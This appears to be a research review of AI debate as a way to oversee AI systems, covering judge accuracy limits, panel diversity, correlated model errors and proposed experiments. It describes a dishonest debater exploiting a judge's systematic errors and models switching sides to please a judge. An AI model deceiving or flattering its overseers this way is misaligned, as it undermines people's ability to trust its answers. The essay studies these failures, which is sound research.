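A debater who can choose what to argue about makes this worse. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If a judge gets 10 percent of claims wrong, a dishonest debater could steer the argument towards those claims and win far more than 10 percent of the time. If three judges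 are each wrong about different claims, no single claim will mislead a majority of them.

Carro's results give this idea some support. In seven-member panels drawn at random from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of seven identical models became slightly less accurate. But members of the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so either kind of variety could have made the difference. Increasing a panel from three members to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy.

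After the debate, human groups in which most members had started with the correct general belief gave the right verdict 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent for groups in which most had started with the wrong one. Carro and colleagues did not test voting by panels of different models. Their debaters had to defend fixed statements, so they could not look for claims that most jurors would get wrong.

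## What does human disagreement predict for model debates on questions with little evidence?

Well-informed people who argue about AI risk or the origin of COVID-19 mostly finish about as far apart as they started. A debate between two models on the same questions might still help a judge, depending on why people fail to agree, because only some of the reasons would also affect models and their judges.

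### The most a judge can learn

Suppose a new drug is equally likely to work or not, and the only evidence is one laboratory test that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. A positive result raises the odds that the drug works from 1 to 1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. The judge can do no better than follow the test, so the best attainable accuracy, meaning the accuracy of an ideal judge who uses all the available evidence correctly, is 60 percent. Two brilliant debaters who know only the test result can explain it, but they can't make it more reliable. If the test were right 95 percent of the time, the limit would be 95 percent.

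A debate can bring a judge closer to this limit, for instance by explaining how often such tests fail, or push the judge further from it. If eloquence has nothing to do with the truth, a judge who sides with the more eloquent debater will be right only half the time. A judge can also follow the test but become too sure of it. The table uses the score from Michael and colleagues, without their deduction for extra rounds. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who always says 50–50 scores −1.

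| How often the test is right | Most a judge can gain over guessing | Average score of an ideal judge | Average score of a judge who is always 90% sure of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | −0.97 | −1.42 |
| 95% | 45 points | −0.29 | −0.31 |

When the evidence is weak, a good debate can help the judge only a little, and a debate that makes the judge overconfident is worse than no debate.

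*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies a general version of this limit to models that send each other messages. If the models write their messages M from some material C, the messages can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than the material does. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much information one variable contains about another. An ideal reader of the material could write the same messages, so it gains nothing by reading the messages instead.

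Debaters who have seen something the judge hasn't can still raise the judge's accuracy, because what they have seen counts as available evidence. New observations would raise the limit on accuracy, though slowly if they are weak. For example, going from one test that is right 60 percent of the time to three independent tests of that kind would raise the limit only from 60 to about 65 percent.

### When reasoning is in short supply

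Real judges can fail to work out what their information implies. Someone who wants to know how many primes there are below a million already has all the information needed, so the best attainable accuracy is 100 percent, but most people would get the answer wrong without help. Debaters can supply the missing reasoning, which is why a critic could help the judges in the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues even though those judges saw the whole problem. *PACE* (2026) similarly argues that the information limit favours a single model only if that model reasons as well over long material as over short. Otherwise, several models can do better.

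Forecasts need reasoning as well as observations. A forecaster who gives a war a 10 percent chance this year and a 5 percent chance over the next ten years has made a mistake, and a debater can point it out without new facts. But the forecaster still won't know which number was wrong. On questions like extinction by 2100, debaters can probably make a judge's estimates more consistent without making them much more accurate.

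### Discussion without new information

Experiments in which models discuss a question among themselves give some idea of what talk alone can add. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Computer scientists often call this debate too, but no model is assigned a side and there is no separate judge. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this procedure with a simple vote on the first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

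| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For the Qwen model, the whole advantage of voting without discussion came from arithmetic. The copies scored 99 percent on arithmetic without discussion and 76 percent after two rounds of discussion. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73 percent.

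Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model that represents each participant's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each answer. Suppose a participant's urn holds three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so the participant answers correctly 60 percent of the time. The participant then reads five answers from others with the same beliefs and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five are correct, which makes six correct balls out of ten, or 60 percent again. Everyone's belief in the correct answer may rise in a discussion where it comes up five times and fall in one where it comes up once, but the average over many discussions does not change. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

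The proof assumes that each participant's belief matches the average belief of those it reads, and that participants count answers without examining the reasons for them. People solved the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick by examining the reasons. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this step to the mathematics. Belief in the correct answer then rises on average, but only if a participant's own checking favours that answer more than the participant already did, and the gain shrinks with each round. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), discussion also helps if participants give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right.

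Discussion can improve accuracy if participants can recognise a better answer. On a question with little evidence, they can still catch bad arithmetic or a forgotten fact, but they can't check which of two reasonable forecasts will come true.

### Which causes of disagreement would carry over?

Some of the reasons people disagree should matter less for models. A model doesn't lose colleagues or a career by conceding a point. It doesn't get bored and drop out, as many experts did in the persuasion tournament. But a human judge can still get tired or want one side to win.

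Missing evidence affects models as much as it affects people. Well-read debaters can tell a judge about more of the existing evidence, but there is no record of what AI will do by 2100.

The judge's starting assumptions also carry over in full to the verdict. Suppose two judges read the same debate and agree that its arguments are twice as likely to be available if an AI catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A judge who began by giving catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance should end at 0.2 percent, and one who began at 25 percent should end at 40 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the debate has given them no reason to agree on how likely catastrophe is.

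The difficulty of settling long arguments partly carries over from human debates to model debates. A model can check a chain of 30 claims that might try a person's patience, and it can write out every step. But the steps in a forecast are often guesses about how companies or governments will behave, which the judge can't look up. Michael and colleagues warned that on some questions, both debaters might do best by making arguments too complex for the judge to understand, which would end in a stalemate.

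Debaters who are assigned a side face a difficulty that the human forecasters did not. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues told the debaters that they could not concede or abandon their statement. If the evidence supports a probability of 60 percent, an honest debater would argue that one answer is slightly more likely than the other, but neither debater could do so under these rules.

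### Copies that make the same mistakes

Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent answers:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten answers count as ten independent answers if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1.

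In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate 529 quantities that people can usually only approximate. For a typical model, the correlation between the errors in repeated answers was about 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Combining 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Three rounds of discussion reduced disagreement within teams by 93 percent but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the teams' near-consensus was not a sign of greater accuracy.

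Most of these models were small, and the correlation is high partly because some questions are much harder than others for everyone. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the Eiffel Tower experiment, where averaging the answers of just four groups of people removed about half the error.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known answer. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Weaker models made different mistakes. Adding five of them to a panel of six strong judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90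 to 91.5 percent.

The two sides of an AI debate must argue for different answers, but they can still share an assumption that neither questions. If both copies of the model assume that new technologies spread at the pace of old ones, for example, the judge may never hear the alternative. An opponent's failure to refute a claim is therefore weaker support for it when both debaters have the same blind spots. The AI-risk collaboration did not have this problem, because its organisers had recruited people who started from different assumptions.

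### Debates without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They first asked four models for their opinions several times, in different words, and kept the 145 of 300 questions on which every model answered consistently. Their results therefore cover only debates in which the models had stable opinions.

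In some of the debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing its side. The researchers had written the description to conflict with the model's opinion. A model that put duty before revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description. Letting debaters choose their side may therefore bring back social pressure in another form, as they tell the judge what the judge wants to hear. When good evidence exists, an opponent can use it against a debater who does this.

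The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not told to play the character in the description. It tended to favour the same side of a question whoever was arguing. On average, its more common verdict on a question made up 78 percent of its verdicts after consultancies and 84 to 86 percent after debates. Tossing a coin would give 58 to 64 percent, depending on the number of repeats. Carro and colleagues suspected that the judge's prior beliefs had decided many of the debates, but they did not measure those beliefs, and one side of a question may have had better arguments every time.

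Models were also more persuasive when they defended their own opinion. Carro and colleagues saw this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On these questions, however, an opinion can be sincere without being right. The judge may have found the debaters' sincere arguments more convincing only because it had learned similar opinions from similar text. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' opinions, it rated the arguments the models did not believe as clearer and more relevant.

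Disputes about values raise a further problem, which Julian Michael described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Developers could agree on standards for judging whether a claim is true. But people want different things, so an argument that matters to one person may be irrelevant to another, and a debater would have to know whose values the verdict should serve.

### Tariffs, lollipops and a judge from 1800

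Critics of debate often point to public argument, where a short false idea can beat a long true one. A politician can say that a tariff on steel saves jobs, and viewers can picture the steelworkers. It takes longer to explain that more expensive steel may destroy more jobs at the companies that buy it, and the longer explanation gives an opponent more to attack. If the honest case needs 20 steps, and at each one a clever objection has a 2 percent chance of wrongly turning the judge against it, the honest debater will lose about a third of the time.

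In a related argument, debaters are like competing companies. Competition pushes companies to supply what customers want as cheaply as possible. But if customers always expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they actually get, an efficient market will produce too many lollipops. Similarly, competition pushes debaters to make the arguments that judges find most persuasive, so if judges have a consistent bias, better debaters will exploit it more fully.

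Two studies in which persuaders faced no opponent support part of this. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models arguing for correct answers raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did, and models arguing for wrong answers lowered it more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human persuaders. Human persuaders did significantly better when they were defending the truth, but for models the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

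AI debate differs from a politician's speech mainly because each debater faces an opponent. Viewers of the speech may never hear the reply, whereas the judge of a debate reads both sides, and the debaters are equally able. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts, the opposite of what the lollipop argument predicts. But those judges could rely on verified quotations, so the experiments provide little evidence about questions where neither side has much to quote.

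The 2022 blog post *The limits of AI safety via debate* considers a judge who lacks the concepts needed to understand the question. For example, a time traveller trying to convince a judge in 1800 that they had played the video game Fortnite that morning would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet, while an equally clever opponent denied the claim. The post also raises the concern that judges may be impatient or may hide their confusion in front of others.

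The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the judge doesn't need to understand electricity fully, only to find one debater's claim about it more plausible than the other's. He also thought that judges who care about AI safety would have good reason to be careful. The post's author accepted most of this but raised a harder case, in which our physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from the textbooks, while the honest one needs time to establish a new theory, and the judge may stop listening before then. Shah answered that the honest debater could start by pointing out where the textbooks fail and introduce the new theory later. The two agreed that the outcome depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

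Shah's answer is convincing for physics, because the honest debater can point to observations that the textbooks get wrong. A time traveller in 1800, for example, could have produced a spark. Fewer such tests exist for forecasts about the distant future. Each debater can find weak points in the other's account, and the judge may doubt both without learning which is more likely.

The best argument for debate is that it can work even if the debaters never agree. The forecasters' failure to converge shows how hard it is to change the minds of committed people, but a judge can start without a commitment. The judges of the Rootclaim debate reached a verdict that the loser never accepted. In his talk, Michael described the goal as a judge whose confidence is reliable enough to avoid serious mistakes. A judge who finishes at 60 percent when the evidence supports 60 percent meets that goal, even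 if both debaters still insist on their own answers.

Human disagreement is still relevant because the forecasters also judged each other's arguments and hardly changed their estimates. They may have been too stubborn, in which case a neutral judge might learn more from the same arguments. Or the arguments may have contained little evidence, in which case a neutral judge shouldn't change their estimate much either. We can't tell from the disagreement which explanation is right, but a judge who became very confident after reading the same arguments would have reason to be suspicious of that confidence.

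### Forecasts that someone can score

Researchers can study discussion under uncertainty by asking about the near future and waiting for the answers. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. Three models made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and revised their own. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with the same information, their error fell by 4 percent (p = 0.017). The probability they typically gave to what happened rose from about 60.6 to 61.8 percent. Three copies of one model did slightly worse after the exchange, though the difference could be due to chance.

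The improvement is small and was the only significant result among four comparisons, so it may not be real. Schneider and Schramm also wanted to test whether models benefit from pooling different facts, but they couldn't because the extra facts they supplied did not improve the forecasts in the first place.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, using 375 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They collected up to 30 documents for each question. Three copies of a small GPT model each read the same half of the documents and a separate share of the rest, then exchanged forecasts and reasons. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

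| Arrangement | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided documents, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Divided documents, one exchange | 0.178 |
| Divided documents, two exchanges | 0.196 |
| Divided documents, one exchange of forecasts without reasons | 0.211 |
| Everyone reads every document, one exchange | 0.193 |

Giving reasons seems to have mattered most, since exchanging numbers alone did not help. This fits the hidden-profile experiments. The benefit of dividing the documents is less certain. When Li and colleagues repeated the main arrangement three times with the same model, the average score after the exchange was 0.189, hardly better than the 0.193 for copies that had all read everything.

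These gains are consistent with the information limit, because the three copies had only the documents that a single model could have read. The best single-model method scored 0.201, so one model was evidently not making full use of those documents. *SocietyBench* (2026), by contrast, tested three systems for coordinating several models on forecasts of social events, and all three did worse than the underlying model alone, mainly because their probabilities became less reliable.

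None of these three experiments had two debaters trying to persuade a separate judge, so they can't show whether AI debate improves forecasts. They also concerned events with plenty of news coverage.

### Results that would separate the two positions

A direct test would have models debate forecasting questions, ask a judge for a probability before and after each debate, and score both against the outcomes. If debate helps, it should improve the judge's score more than reading one model's balanced summary of the same material would. If the sceptics are right, the judge should become more confident without becoming more accurate.

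Testing whether debate helps on questions with little evidence takes many questions, because weak evidence limits how much a judge's accuracy can improve. Suppose debate raises a judge's accuracy to halfway between guessing and the best attainable level. If that best level is 95 percent, an experiment needs about 36 questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the judge did better than guessing, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it is 60 percent, the experiment needs about 780. Most debate experiments have been far too small to detect the smaller benefit.

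Experimenters could avoid the wait by inventing the cases. A computer could decide at random whether a fictional drug works, then generate test reports that are right 60 percent of the time in weak cases and 95 percent of the time in strong ones. The experimenters would then know exactly how confident an ideal judge should be. They could also train the debaters to be more persuasive and see what changes. Supporters of debate should expect judges' confidence to approach the ideal level and stay there, at about 60 percent in the weak cases. If the lollipop argument is right, judges of the weak cases will become more certain as the debaters improve, while the judges' accuracy stays the same or falls.

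Another test is to vary the debaters. If shared assumptions are a serious problem, judges should do better when two different models debate than when two copies of the same model do, and the difference should be largest on questions where the copies give the same answer before the debate. If changing the debaters makes no difference, the lack of evidence is probably the larger obstacle.
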